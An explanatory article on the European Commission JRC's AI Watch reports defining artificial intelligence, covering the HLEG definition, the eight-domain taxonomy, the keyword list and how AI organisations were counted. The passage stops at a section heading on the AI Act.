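# The Joint Research Centre's operational definition and taxonomy of artificial intelligence (AI Watch, 2020 and 2021)

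## Why the Commission needed a working definition of AI, and where the report started

*AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a technical report on how to identify companies, research groups and activities in the field of artificial intelligence (AI). Sofia Samoili, Montserrat López Cobo, Emilia Gómez, Giuditta De Prato, Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Blagoj Delipetrev wrote it for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, which published it on 27 February 2020. JRC reports do not state Commission policy. Most of the 90 pages contain existing definitions of AI, collected from documents dated 1955 to 2019. The report adds a taxonomy of the field and a list of keywords for finding AI activity in data. A second edition followed in October 2021.

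The report was written for AI Watch, a service that the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. That month, the Commission and the member states also agreed on a joint programme, summarised in the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Its main target was to raise public and private investment in AI gradually to 20 billion euros a year over the following decade. In the annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), both sides committed to check progress every year and find comparable benchmarks for uptake. According to a footnote, AI Watch was to build the indexes for this work.

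Checking such a target requires a rule for what counts as AI investment. A carmaker's spending on driver assistance might or might not count, and the same goes for spending on a factory robot or a cloud data service. The plan briefly defined AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking action", with some autonomy, to reach specific goals. A statistician could not use that definition to sort ten thousand company descriptions into AI and non-AI.

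The statistician lacks an operational definition, meaning a procedure for deciding cases. A very simple one would count a company as active in AI if the words "deep learning" appear in its business description. A general definition explains what a term means. In 1969, for example, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky famously described AI as the science of getting machines to do what "would require intelligence if done by men". A legal definition settles whom a law binds. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one, which is hard enough to read that the Commission issued separate guidance, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). None of these three kinds of definition can replace another. *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2021), the JRC's second edition, came out after the Commission had proposed a legal definition, yet its abstract describes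 an operational one as "still needed".

### The 55 documents

Samoili and her co-authors wanted a general definition to build on, so they first surveyed existing definitions in 29 policy and institutional documents, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. The earliest source is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the founding document of the field.

Ten of the 55 entries in the collection contain no definition of AI, among them the national strategies of China, Japan and Canada and two of the three market reports. A few others define only human intelligence. Such omissions were common in policy documents at the time. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) reviewed 40 policy and ethics documents on AI from 2017 to 2019 and found that 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it.

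Samoili and colleagues found most existing definitions of AI vague, and they blamed the habit of explaining AI in terms of human intelligence. Minsky's definition shows the problem, because applying it means knowing which human acts require intelligence. Long division requires intelligence when a person does it, yet a pocket calculator can do it too. Psychologists disagree about what intelligence is and how to measure it. Howard Gardner, for example, replaced the single IQ score with several separate intelligences. A definition based on such a disputed concept only looks exact. Samoili and colleagues wrote that most definitions offer "an ideal target rather than a measurable research concept".

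The survey by Krafft and colleagues supports this diagnosis but found a difference between policy documents and researchers. In the policy documents, 57% of the definitions stressed a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Of 86 AI researchers in one of the surveys, 65% preferred a definition in terms of ideal reasoning or of performing a specified task well. Most of the definitions that the JRC report cites for the human comparison come from research published before 2000, so policy writers seem to have kept using the comparison after many researchers had dropped it.

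The report sets intelligence aside and names four common features of the definitions. The first is perception of the environment, including the complexity of the real world. The second is information processing, or collecting and interpreting inputs. The third is decision making, which covers reasoning, learning and acting with some autonomy. The fourth is the achievement of specific goals, which the report treats as the ultimate reason for having AI systems. For each feature, the report lists the documents that contain it. The table below gives the number of documents listed for each feature and compares four definitions against the features, including the definition from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), which the JRC eventually adopted.

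| Feature | Documents listed | Minsky, 1969 | Fogel, 1995 | Kaplan and Haenlein, 2018 | HLEG, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception of the environment | 11 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Information processing | 9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Decision making | 13 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Achievement of goals | 8 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Minsky's definition has none of the four features, because it describes a standard of performance and not how a machine reaches it. David Fogel, a pioneer of evolutionary computation, called a system intelligent if it produces adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments. His definition has three of the features but lacks information processing, and a bacterium swimming towards sugar would arguably meet it. The management scholars Andreas Kaplan and Michael Haenlein defined AI as a system's ability to interpret external data correctly, learn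 from it and use what it has learned to reach goals. Their definition requires learning, so it excludes a chess program that has only handwritten rules.

The counts deserve some caution. The report lists only 13 of the 55 documents under even the most common feature, and the lists are incomplete. For example, the US defence authorisation act of 2018 describes an agent that achieves goals through perception, reasoning and decision making, but the report lists it under none of the four headings. The "common features" are best read as a summary by informed readers, not as the result of systematic coding.

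### The HLEG definition, clause by clause

The Commission had appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), 52 people from universities, civil society and industry, to support its AI strategy. The group published a first version of its definition in December 2018 and the final version, which the JRC used, on 8 April 2019. The 2018 paper, *A definition of AI*, explains much of the thinking behind the wording.

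The definition begins by describing AI systems as "software (and possibly also hardware) systems designed by humans", which excludes purely mechanical devices. A footnote adds that the designers may use AI techniques to optimise the design, so the definition still covers software that other software has helped to design.

The next phrase in the definition is "given a complex goal". The group noted in its 2018 paper that current systems receive their goals from a human being and do not set their own. The paper does not specify how complex a goal must be.

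The systems "act in the physical or digital dimension", so a spam filter acts when it moves a message to another folder. They do this by "perceiving their environment through data acquisition". The group understood perception broadly, and its examples of sensors include a keyboard, a website and a temperature gauge as well as cameras and microphones.

The step after perception is "interpreting the collected structured or unstructured data". Structured data follows a pre-defined organisation, as in a database, while a photograph or a page of prose does not. The next step is "reasoning on the knowledge, or processing the information", derived from the data. The December 2018 version did not include the words about processing information. The group presumably added them to cover systems such as neural networks, which turn inputs into outputs without drawing conclusions from stated facts.

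The chain ends with "deciding the best action(s) to take to achieve the given goal". "Best" reflects the idea of rationality, which the group used in place of intelligence, a concept it too found vague. Rationality means choosing the action that best serves the goal, given certain criteria and the available resources. Real systems often fall short of this because they run out of time and computing power.

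A second sentence widens the scope to cover both rule-based and machine-learning systems, since AI systems "can either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". The Norwegian government's *What is AI?* draws the same contrast in simpler terms: in rule-based systems people define the rules, often from expert experience or regulations, whereas in machine learning the system derives the rules from data. Under the definition, AI systems "can also adapt their behaviour" by analysing how their earlier actions affected the environment. The word "can" makes learning optional. In the 2018 paper, the High-Level Expert Group on AI called systems that never adapt "a very basic version of AI systems", but still counted them as AI.

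In the group's running example, a camera photographs a floor, and software interprets the picture to determine whether the floor is dirty. If it is, the best action is to start the vacuum cleaner. Otherwise, the best action is to do nothing.

### Why the authors chose it

Samoili and colleagues started from the HLEG definition because of its broad coverage. They argued that it covers perception, understanding, interpretation, interaction, decision making, adaptation and the achievement of goals, while other definitions do not address all of these. AI Watch had to track companies, research institutions and government initiatives, and a starting definition that left out a technology would also have missed those working on it.

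The longer list matters because the four common features alone would not have singled out the HLEG text. On the authors' lists, two other texts have all four: a 1998 textbook by David Poole, Alan Mackworth and Randy Goebel, and the one-sentence definition in the Commission's AI strategy of April 2018. The HLEG text is more detailed than that sentence, chiefly on interpretation and adaptation. It was also the convenient choice, although the authors do not mention this. The Commission had set up the HLEG, and one of the group's members, Virginia Dignum, sat on the panel of experts who commented on the JRC report.

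The JRC authors acknowledged that their definition is highly technical. Someone filling in a business survey may not know whether the company's software reasons on knowledge derived from unstructured data. For such uses they accepted simpler wording, either the April 2018 sentence or the description in a 2018 JRC report of AI as any machine or algorithm that can observe its environment, learn, and then take intelligent action or propose decisions. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had started from the April 2018 sentence for its 2021 survey of enterprises and added a list of technologies that a manager could recognise, such as speech recognition and machine learning. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, criticises technical definitions in general for neglecting the social purpose of AI. That omission matters less for finding AI activity than for judging its effects.

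### A thermostat and a spreadsheet

A definition can cover every feature of AI and still include things that hardly anyone would call AI. A plain digital thermostat set to 20 degrees is an example. It runs software that people designed, and a person gives it a goal. It acquires data through a temperature sensor, compares the reading with 20, and chooses whether to switch the boiler on or off. "If below 20, heat" is a symbolic rule. The thermostat never adapts, but adaptation is optional. It has all four common features, and only the word "complex" excludes it.

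The HLEG's definition does not define "complex", and the complexity of a goal may not distinguish AI from a thermostat. The HLEG's floor cleaner follows the same logic as the thermostat, with one condition and two possible actions, and a clean floor is no more complex a goal than a warm room. The cleaner is harder to build because a photograph is harder to interpret than a number, but the definition sets no minimum difficulty for interpretation.

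Poole, Mackworth and Goebel listed thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs and airplanes, but reserved the term "intelligent agent" for something that also learns from experience and copes with changing goals. A plain thermostat fails that test. A smart thermostat that learns a household's habits comes closer to passing, and the European Commission used one as an example of AI on the first page of its 2018 plan. The HLEG could not have adopted the test without excluding systems with handwritten rules, which make up much of early AI.

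Spreadsheets are similarly hard to classify. A sheet that adds up a column has no goal and takes no decision, so it is fairly safely outside the definition. But a shopkeeper might type in the day's stock and add a formula that places an order whenever fewer than 50 items remain. The keyboard is a sensor by the HLEG's account, and the order is a digital action. If the shopkeeper then adds an optimisation routine that picks the cheapest delivery schedule, the sheet uses a technique that the HLEG places within AI. The definition does not specify which of these changes turns ordinary software into AI.

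Experts do not agree on such cases either. Krafft and colleagues asked 98 AI researchers to classify six technologies without giving them a definition. About 93% classified Apple's voice assistant Siri as AI, and none classified binoculars that way. Only 60% said the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner similar to the HLEG's example, was AI. Lawyers have the same difficulty. According to Fox Rothschild's *The European Commission recently issued a formula for identifying Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), the Commission's guidance on the AI Act excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, which would rule out the plain thermostat. But another law firm, Linklaters, thinks in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* (2025) that a grey area between "dumb code and smart AI" was unavoidable.

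The HLEG wrote its definition for its own papers and warned that the description was "a very crude oversimplification" of the field. Samoili and colleagues recorded that warning in their entry on the definition but did not try to improve the definition itself. Instead, they used the list of keywords to set the boundary of AI "in a practical way".

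## How the taxonomy and keyword list were built, and how they sort cases

The operational definition consists of a taxonomy that divides AI into eight domains and 16 subdomains, and a list of 157 keywords for finding them in text. Samoili and colleagues took the core of the taxonomy from the HLEG, which sorts AI techniques into two groups: reasoning and decision making, and learning and perception. They turned these groups into five core domains, which represent the basic goals of AI research, and added three transversal domains for matters that cut across all five.

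| Type | Domain | Subdomains | What it covers | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Reasoning | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common sense reasoning | Turning data into knowledge and inferring facts from it | 13 |
| Core | Planning | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation | Designing and carrying out a series of actions | 9 |
| Core | Learning | Machine learning | Improving from experience without explicit programming | 41 |
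| Core | Communication | Natural language processing | Understanding and producing human language | 13 |
| Core | Perception | Computer vision; audio processing | Interpreting images and sound | 19 |
| Transversal | Integration and interaction | Multi-agent systems; robotics and automation; connected and automated vehicles | Combining these abilities in machines that deal with the world and with each other | 21 |
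| Transversal | Services | AI services | Ready-made AI software and computing, often sold through the cloud | 30 |
| Transversal | Ethics and philosophy | AI ethics; philosophy of AI | Questions such as fairness, transparency and the nature of AI | 11 |

AI Watch included the transversal domains because it had to track companies and governments as well as laboratories. The HLEG's division is academic and has no obvious place for a firm that rents out speech recognition built by others, or for a ministry that writes rules on transparency.

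### Why the domains overlap

The taxonomy's domains overlap by design. Computer vision relies heavily on machine learning, yet researchers treat it as a field of its own, with its own conference sessions. It is also a component of robots and virtual assistants. The overlap allows a self-driving car project to be classified under perception, planning and vehicles, without anyone having to choose between them. Because one activity may appear in several domains, adding up the domain counts can count it more than once.

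The keywords overlap in the same way. "Gradient descent", the standard procedure for training neural networks, is listed under planning because it is a form of optimisation. "Reinforcement learning" is listed under learning, but "Q-learning", a type of reinforcement learning, is listed under multi-agent systems. An article on training a neural network could therefore be classified under both planning and learning.

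The taxonomy includes robotics, although many robots contain no AI. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement, for example, does not perceive or decide anything. Samoili and colleagues acknowledged this, but included the field because recent AI techniques have affected it so much. The taxonomy also includes ethics, although a philosopher who writes about unfair credit scoring does not build any AI. Samoili and colleagues regarded this work as the application of ethical principles to AI, not as an intrinsic part of it. They included it because it gets a lot of attention in policy documents and public debate, and because AI Watch was supposed to track the impact of AI on society. Including ethics is reasonable for a map of everyone concerned with AI, but not for a measure of AI production.

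### From 57,850 keywords to a short list

The authors built the keyword list in six steps. They first searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 with "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords. They chose these years so that the list would include recent terms and older ones, even some that had fallen out of use.

Many articles about AI never use the phrase "artificial intelligence". The team therefore looked at which journals had published the articles it found, kept the 137 specialised ones, and took every article they had published in the three years. It kept journals like *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* but would have excluded *Physics of Life Reviews*, even though that journal had published some articles related to AI. This produced 25,600 articles, half of them from 2009, with 57,850 different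 keywords. The team took the 300 most frequent keywords from each year and removed generic terms, which left at most 900 keywords, fewer than 2% of the total. Ranking each year separately at least prevented the large batch from 2009 from dominating the list.

The JRC team looked for new keywords in journals and not in conference papers, an odd choice because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The team knew this, since *The AI techno-economic complex System* (Righi, Samoili and colleagues, 2020), its companion study of AI activity worldwide, collected research papers from ten leading AI conferences and no journals. Relying on journals may be one reason the finished list has no entry for language models, although researchers had presented the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots, at a conference in 2017.

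The second step added business terms from company descriptions. These do not come with keywords, so the authors found the most frequent single words, pairs and triples of words and picked out the relevant ones by hand. In the third step, in-house researchers reviewed all the candidate terms and merged synonyms and spelling variants. They gave priority to terms that appeared in both the articles and the company descriptions.

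### What topic modelling found

Until this point, the list had depended on word counts and staff judgement. In the fourth step, the authors applied topic modelling, which they described as free of the bias that experts might introduce, to about 64,000 documents on research and industrial activity.

Topic modelling sorts documents into themes that nobody has defined beforehand. A program looks for words that tend to occur in the same documents. "Lane", "pedestrian" and "braking" might form one group, and "voice", "microphone" and "accent" another. The program then estimates how much of each document belongs to each theme, so a patent for a voice-controlled car might be 60% driving and 40% speech. Each theme is only a list of words with probabilities, and a person has to decide how many themes the program should look for and what to call them.

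The JRC's model produced six themes: robotics, computer vision, connected and automated vehicles, machine learning, natural language processing and AI services. The JRC added the most relevant words from each theme to the keyword list, unless they were already there.

Righi and colleagues described in more detail how they applied the method to a closely related collection of 50,697 documents. They ran the model with three to ten themes and found that three to six gave coherent results. They chose six because 24 of the 55 documents in the JRC's survey of definitions supported that number. To name the themes, they shortened automatic summaries of each theme's leading words, and one in-house AI expert then evaluated the names.

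These choices leave room for judgement. Righi and colleagues called their largest theme "theoretical methods". Its counterpart in the JRC report appears to be "machine learning", since the other five themes match. The name "machine learning" suggests that the theme contained no work on logic and planning, which "theoretical methods" could include.

None of the model's six themes is about reasoning, planning or ethics, which are three of the taxonomy's eight domains. Samoili and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the results converge with the taxonomy. Each theme does have a counterpart in the taxonomy, but the way the JRC collected its documents could have produced much of that agreement.

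The report describes the 64,000 documents as AI activities but does not explain how they were selected. Two related studies strongly suggest how it was done. *The AI Techno-Economic Segment Analysis* (De Prato, López Cobo and colleagues, 2019) found the same six themes in 57,722 documents and used a dictionary of keywords to decide which activities belonged to AI. Righi and colleagues listed the 15 terms they used to search general databases. They also included sources that cover only AI, which needed no search.

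The 15 terms include "machine learning", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "robotics" and "automated vehicle", so five of the six themes, all except AI services, correspond to something the team had searched for. If the JRC assembled the 64,000 documents in the same way, which seems very likely, the model was bound to find something like these five themes, so its agreement with the taxonomy is weak evidence that the taxonomy is right.

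Circularity does not explain why no theme about reasoning emerged, since "knowledge representation and reasoning" was one of the 15 search terms. Probably too few documents dealt with reasoning for the topic model to pick it up. Of the documents Righi and colleagues collected, 58% were patent applications, 33% were company descriptions and only 9% were research papers, so an old branch of AI with few patents may not have been common enough. Planning and ethics were not among the search terms, so their absence from the themes is weak evidence that they fall outside AI.

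### What the experts added

In the fifth step, in-house researchers made a selection and outside specialists in several areas of AI reviewed it. The specialists advised the authors to widen the list to areas that the research and industrial sources had not covered well. In the sixth and last step, the authors added knowledge representation and reasoning, AI ethics, and the keywords for both, then finalized the taxonomy and the list.

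At this stage they also drew on AITopics, a website where the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sorts documents about AI by subject, and on the categories under which researchers submit papers to the major AI conferences, where "planning and scheduling" is a standard entry. The working group that drafted Spain's AI strategy supplied further terms.

Using experts to fill gaps in the data is sensible, but the acknowledgements name a panel of only six, which is small for a field this broad. Two of the members worked at the JRC. A third, Ramón López de Mántaras, had coordinated the Spanish working group, so his views could reach the list by two routes. Samoili and colleagues said openly that they consulted only "a small number of AI experts". They did not publish the experts' comments, so it is hard to tell how much the panel disagreed about the boundary.

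### The rule for ambiguous keywords

The list contains words such as "safety", "security", "classification" and "central processing unit". Searching for these words alone would return many documents unrelated to AI, so the authors distinguished two kinds of keyword. An intrinsic keyword, such as "deep learning", "face recognition", "swarm intelligence" or "unsupervised learning", is enough by itself to classify a document as AI. A non-intrinsic keyword, such as "industrial robot", "clustering" or "accountability", counts only when an intrinsic one appears with it.

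The table applies the rule to five company descriptions, all of them invented.

| Invented description | Keywords found | Counted as AI? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We make face recognition gates for airports." | face recognition (intrinsic) | yes | yes |
| "We install industrial robots that repeat one fixed weld." | industrial robot (non-intrinsic) | no | yes |
| "Our industrial robots use deep learning to pick loose parts from a bin." | deep learning (intrinsic); industrial robot (non-intrinsic) | yes | yes |
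| "Our summer camps encourage deep learning and teamwork." | deep learning (intrinsic) | yes | no: false positive |
| "Our software studies X-rays and warns doctors of likely fractures." | none | no | no: false negative |

The company with the bin-picking robots enters the data through the intrinsic keyword "deep learning", and "industrial robot" then helps to place it under robotics as well as learning. Samoili and colleagues recommended using a short list of intrinsic keywords to find AI activity and the full list to classify what the search has found.

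The summer camp is included because teachers use "deep learning" to mean study that aims at understanding and not just memorising. The X-ray company almost certainly uses a neural network, but it is left out because it describes what its product does for doctors and does not mention the technique. Righi and colleagues noted that some real companies, such as carmakers, do not appear among the industrial activities because they use AI in only part of their products and the core description of their business does not mention it. These companies appear only if they have applied for an AI patent or published an AI paper.

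In effect, the procedure classifies descriptions of technology rather than the technology itself. A plain thermostat comes very close to meeting the HLEG definition, but the procedure excludes it because its manufacturer has no reason to mention neural networks. If the manufacturer adds "deep learning" to its company profile, however, the manufacturer counts as an AI company regardless of what the thermostat does.

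Anyone who wants to repeat the search from the published list also has to guess at some details. Samoili and colleagues named four intrinsic and seven non-intrinsic keywords as examples and did not label the other 146 as either. Neither "artificial intelligence" nor "machine learning" is on the list as a keyword in its own right. Presumably the JRC searched for both anyway, as Righi and colleagues did.

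### How often the method goes wrong

The authors did not report how often the keyword list misclassifies companies. They wrote that a search with only intrinsic keywords has "an expected low proportion of false positives", but they gave no figure and did not estimate how many AI companies the search misses.

It would have been fairly easy to check for false positives by reading a few hundred randomly chosen hits and counting the mistakes. Missed companies are harder to count, because most of the descriptions a search rejects have nothing to do with AI, and a checker would have to read a great many to find the exceptions. But missed companies matter at least as much. The rule for ambiguous keywords reduces false positives at the risk of more false negatives, which may not be spread evenly across countries. A country whose AI work happens inside car companies could look weaker than one with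 many start-ups that advertise their AI.

In *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) used keywords without such a rule. They collected AI terms from Wikipedia and more than 20 other online glossaries, removed very general words such as "software" and "algorithm" by hand, and kept 594 terms, nearly four times as many as the JRC. They selected every paper with at least one of these terms in its title or abstract. The search returned about 2.7 million papers, and 1.09 million remained after the team limited the collection to 1970 to 2017 and to established journals and conferences.

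One of the 594 terms is "cluster analysis", a statistical technique that biologists and market researchers use without thinking of it as AI. The JRC's rule would not select a paper for the word "clustering" alone. Gargiulo and colleagues found that 48% of their papers came from outside computer science, mathematics and statistics. They took this as evidence of how far AI had spread into other sciences, though some of those papers may just use ordinary statistics.

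The longer list found parts of AI that the JRC's topic model had missed. Gargiulo and colleagues grouped their terms into 15 specialities by how often they occurred together. These include expert systems and logic programming, which both belong to reasoning, so a broad enough set of terms can detect reasoning without experts adding it back. None of the 15 specialities or the JRC's six themes is about ethics, so ethics seems to be in the taxonomy because policymakers cared about it.

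Gargiulo and colleagues also ranked their terms by how closely each is connected to the rest. The innermost group has 25 terms, including "machine learning" and "support vector machine", a classic method for sorting data into categories. The JRC could have used a ranking like this to help choose its intrinsic keywords, but it would still have needed judgement, because a term can be central to AI and also have other uses. "Cluster analysis", which does have other uses, ranks just outside the innermost group.

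### A list meant to be revised

Samoili and colleagues argued that AI changes quickly, so they designed a process that the Joint Research Centre could repeat, and they intended the keywords to be "dynamically updated" as the technology developed. The Centre published a second edition 20 months later.

Revising the list is a good answer to the complaint that it lacks a recent term, but a weaker answer to the missing error rate, since a new list can be wrong as often as the old one. Revision also complicates the yearly monitoring for which AI Watch needed a definition. If the JRC adds a keyword, its count of AI companies can rise even though no company has changed what it does. To compare two years fairly, the JRC would have to search both years' data with the same list.

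## The 2021 edition and what the definition was used for

The Joint Research Centre published the second edition on 29 October 2021. The same six authors extended their collection of definitions to 2021 with newer reports from policy, research and industry, and added the legal definition from the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The new report was 119 pages long, about a third longer than the first. The operational definition still consisted of a taxonomy and a list of keywords, and the abstract mentions no new domains or keywords.

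The second edition also briefly describes other ways to classify AI. The table lists them and applies each one to a hypothetical robot that uses deep learning to pick loose parts from a bin.

| Way of classifying | What it sorts by | The bin-picking robot |
|---|---|---|
| JRC taxonomy | Field of AI research or activity | Learning, perception, robotics |
| Family of algorithms | The method and the theoretical model behind it | Neural networks |
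| Cognitive ability | The mental ability that the system reproduces | Visual perception |
| Function | What the system does | Recognising and locating objects |
| Economic sector | The industry that uses it | Manufacturing |
| Business function | The part of the company that uses it | Production |

The 2021 edition describes these approaches as complementary to its taxonomy and useful for other kinds of study. An economist who wants to know which jobs AI might change could start from cognitive abilities. A ministry that wants to know whether farms use AI needs a classification by economic sector, because the taxonomy would put software that inspects crops and software that inspects X-rays together under computer vision.

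### Counting the world's AI organisations

The JRC designed the taxonomy to help AI Watch map who works on AI and where. Official industry statistics could not show this because they have no category for AI, and AI Watch found that other available data were often incomplete and not comparable across countries. The JRC therefore used its techno-economic segments (TES) method, which it had already tried on photonics, the technology of light. The method searches records of companies, patents and research for keywords and links each record to the organisation behind it.

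With this method, Righi and colleagues found 29,094 organisations active in AI between 2009 and 2018. The Joint Research Centre's 2021 policy brief, *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape*, extended the period to 2020 and raised the count to about 44,600. The brief covers companies, research institutes and government bodies that had AI as their core business, applied for an AI patent, or published at a leading AI or robotics conference.

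| | Organisations | Share of world total | Per billion euros of GDP | Activities per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13,762 | 31% | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| China | 11,381 | 26% | 0.62 | 6.43 |
| EU | 5,932 | 13% | 0.34 | 1.40 |
| United Kingdom | 3,178 | 7% | 0.98 | 1.25 |

An activity is a patent application, a research paper or a firm's main business. Israel has the most organisations relative to its GDP, about 2.5 per billion euros. Within the EU, Germany leads with about 1,140 organisations, followed by France with 1,100.

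The EU had 18.7% of the organisations in the earlier study, which included the UK in the EU figure. The EU and the UK together had about 20% in 2021, so the apparent sharp fall in the EU's share comes from leaving out the UK. *AI Watch Index 2021* (Righi, Pineda León and colleagues, 2022) states that the UK had accounted for more than half of the organisations in the EU before Brexit, but the counts in the table give 35%.

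Righi, Pineda León and colleagues also confirmed that AI Watch used the operational definition to detect and describe AI activity. The brief does not list its search terms, so it is unclear how many of the 157 keywords went into the count. Its results show how much the count depends on where the JRC looked for keywords and what it counted as AI.

Firms make up 94% of the organisations. Chinese and European firms were mostly counted for different reasons. About 8,000 Chinese firms have another core business and are included because they applied for an AI patent. Only 1,700 Chinese firms have AI as their core business and no patents, compared with more than 5,000 in the EU. The count therefore includes a Chinese steelmaker with one AI patent application but leaves out a European steelmaker that uses AI every day and patents nothing. The Index warns that government subsidies and lower quality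 standards had inflated Chinese patent filings, so the count may overstate China's dominance in AI.

The patents also affect the finding that the EU specialises in robotics and AI services. The Joint Research Centre measured specialisation by dividing a field's share of a country's activities by its share of activities worldwide. Autonomous robotics accounts for 7.4% of EU activities and 2.1% of the world's, so the EU scores 3.5. In AI services it scores 2.7. But the figures in the brief imply that China accounts for more than half of all activities worldwide, most of them patents in other fields. These patents lower the worldwide shares of robotics and services, which makes other countries look more specialised in them. In AI services, the UK (3.1) and India (3.8) score higher than the EU. The share of activities in AI services is only 1.2 times as high in the EU as in the United States,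 and the share in robotics is 1.6 times as high.

Country totals also depend on what counts as AI. The JRC's topic model produced nine themes instead of the earlier study's six, and automation, which had shared a theme with robotics, became a theme of its own. The brief describes this theme as covering machines that perform repetitive tasks and need reprogramming for new ones, though some have "intelligent control modules" that respond to, for example, a temperature sensor, much as a thermostat does. China leads the world in this theme, and Chinese firms with AI patents concentrate on it, so a stricter definition that excluded such machines would probably reduce China's total more than the EU's.

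### A partial check for missing organisations

The JRC did not publish an error rate for its keyword search, but the brief contains something close to a test of how many organisations the method misses. For the EU alone, the JRC added participants in AI-related projects funded by the Commission's research programmes. It had left them out of the world ranking because few organisations outside the EU can get this funding.

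The addition brought in 5,402 new organisations and nearly doubled the EU's total. Only 8% of the project participants appeared elsewhere in the data. The number of organisations rose by around 60% in Germany and France but by more than 200% in Greece, Slovenia, Cyprus and Slovakia. The share of EU activity in autonomous robotics rose from 7% to 24%.

The JRC suggested that many of the firms work in neighbouring fields such as robotics, or use AI for one part of their business. If so, the world ranking leaves out a lot of real AI work, and it understates some countries far more than others. However, some partners in a large research project may contribute no AI. A hospital might only supply patients for a trial. The figure of 5,402 organisations is therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of missing AI developers this check found than as a count of them.

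### The AI Watch Index and university courses

The Index combined the map with other data in 22 indicators on the global landscape, industry, research, technology and society. Several of these indicators hardly depend on the operational definition. The figures on trade in industrial robots, for example, come from United Nations trade statistics.

AI Watch estimated investment separately by adding up spending on items such as specialist staff, training, equipment, software and data. By this estimate, investment rose in all 27 member states between 2018 and 2019. Righi and colleagues considered the EU to be on a promising path to the 20 billion euros a year that the Commission and member states had promised to reach.

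Three of the indicators deal with university education. The researchers searched descriptions of degree programmes for AI content and found it in 2% of master's programmes in Bulgaria and 30% in Slovakia in the 2020–21 academic year. They attributed Slovakia's high figure to the small number of programmes they had found there. The search covered only programmes taught at least partly in English. It found no bachelor's programmes with AI content in Slovenia, but most Slovenian undergraduates presumably study in Slovenian and may still learn about AI. The researchers had concluded from earlier checks that the language restriction had a limited effect overall, but they advised against using the results as an absolute count.

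AI in public administration was harder to include. In its plan for the Index, AI Watch (2021) proposed a separate section on the public sector, with indicators for government purchases of AI and for patents relevant to public services, but the published Index has no such section.

### Why Eurostat asked a simpler question

The TES studies mostly count organisations that develop or sell AI. They provide little information on how many ordinary businesses use it, which AI Watch also had to monitor. Eurostat had only recently begun to cover AI use in its survey of enterprises when the Index came out. Eurostat's simpler definition suited managers, who have to recognise a technology at once when they fill in a questionnaire.

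If a start-up sells 500 bakeries machine-learning software that forecasts their sales, a keyword search will find the start-up but none of the bakeries, whose company descriptions don't mention AI. A survey could find that all 500 bakeries use AI, but some bakers will not know that their software contains machine learning, and others will call any automatic ordering system AI. A keyword search avoids these errors and can cover China and the United States as far back as 2009, but it depends on how companies describe themselves.

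The JRC called the large number of European firms selling AI services a promising sign that other European companies were adopting AI. The inference is weak, because those firms may sell to customers abroad and European companies may buy their AI from American suppliers. Only a survey or sales data could show whether European companies were adopting AI.

### How others judged the taxonomy

The European Institute of Innovation and Technology (EIT), an EU body that supports innovation, reviewed existing frameworks for classifying AI and proposed a consolidated one. In the summary of *Creation of a taxonomy for the European AI ecosystem*, EIT argued that known AI taxonomies in general had to evolve to serve the EU's digital and environmental programmes. It wanted a taxonomy with "a transformational agenda in mind" that was also compatible with older ones. These aims may conflict, because a taxonomy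 that promotes environmental goals would need categories for them, while a statistician comparing 2018 with 2021 needs the categories to stay the same.

Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022) made a more direct criticism in *Artificial intelligence in government*, listing the JRC's second edition among works that treat AI strictly as computation and leave out the ethical, legal and institutional factors that matter when governments use it. This is only partly fair, since ethics is one of the taxonomy's eight domains, but they were right that the taxonomy is a poor tool for studying AI in government. The ethics domain identifies people who work on AI ethics and does not record whether a particular system is fair or whether a citizen can appeal against its decision. Two benefit-fraud detectors that use the same algorithm would get the same classification even if one office checked every result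 and the other checked none.

### A keyword list from before ChatGPT

The 2020 list is now partly out of date. Samoili and colleagues included "generative model" and "chatbot", but not "large language model", "transformer" or "foundation model". Some of these omissions were unavoidable. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in August 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after the second edition.

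A search using the 15 terms from Righi and colleagues' 2020 study would still find a company that offers "chatbots based on large language models", because "chatbot" is one of the terms. It would probably miss a company that "adapts foundation models for law firms". Many such companies also mention artificial intelligence, but the search would catch this only if they wrote out the full phrase, because the abbreviation "AI" is not among the terms. "Large language model" could easily be added. "Transformer" would have to count only alongside a clearer AI term, since the search would otherwise include manufacturers of electrical transformers.

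The taxonomy has needed less revision than the keywords. Language models fit under communication and learning, and the JRC's 2021 brief already described natural language processing as including the generation of text. A single current model, though, can write, interpret images, plan a task and reason about the result, which places it in all five core domains. The taxonomy can still identify such a model as AI, but it no longer helps much to distinguish developers.

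AI Watch still exists and could revise the list. Its website was online in May 2026, and the JRC described AI Watch there as a hub for its scientific research on AI. The latest publications listed included a brief on how the EU's AI policy had developed and a study based on online job advertisements and training courses, where searching for AI skills still requires deciding which words count.

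## What the report contributed to the AI Act's definition

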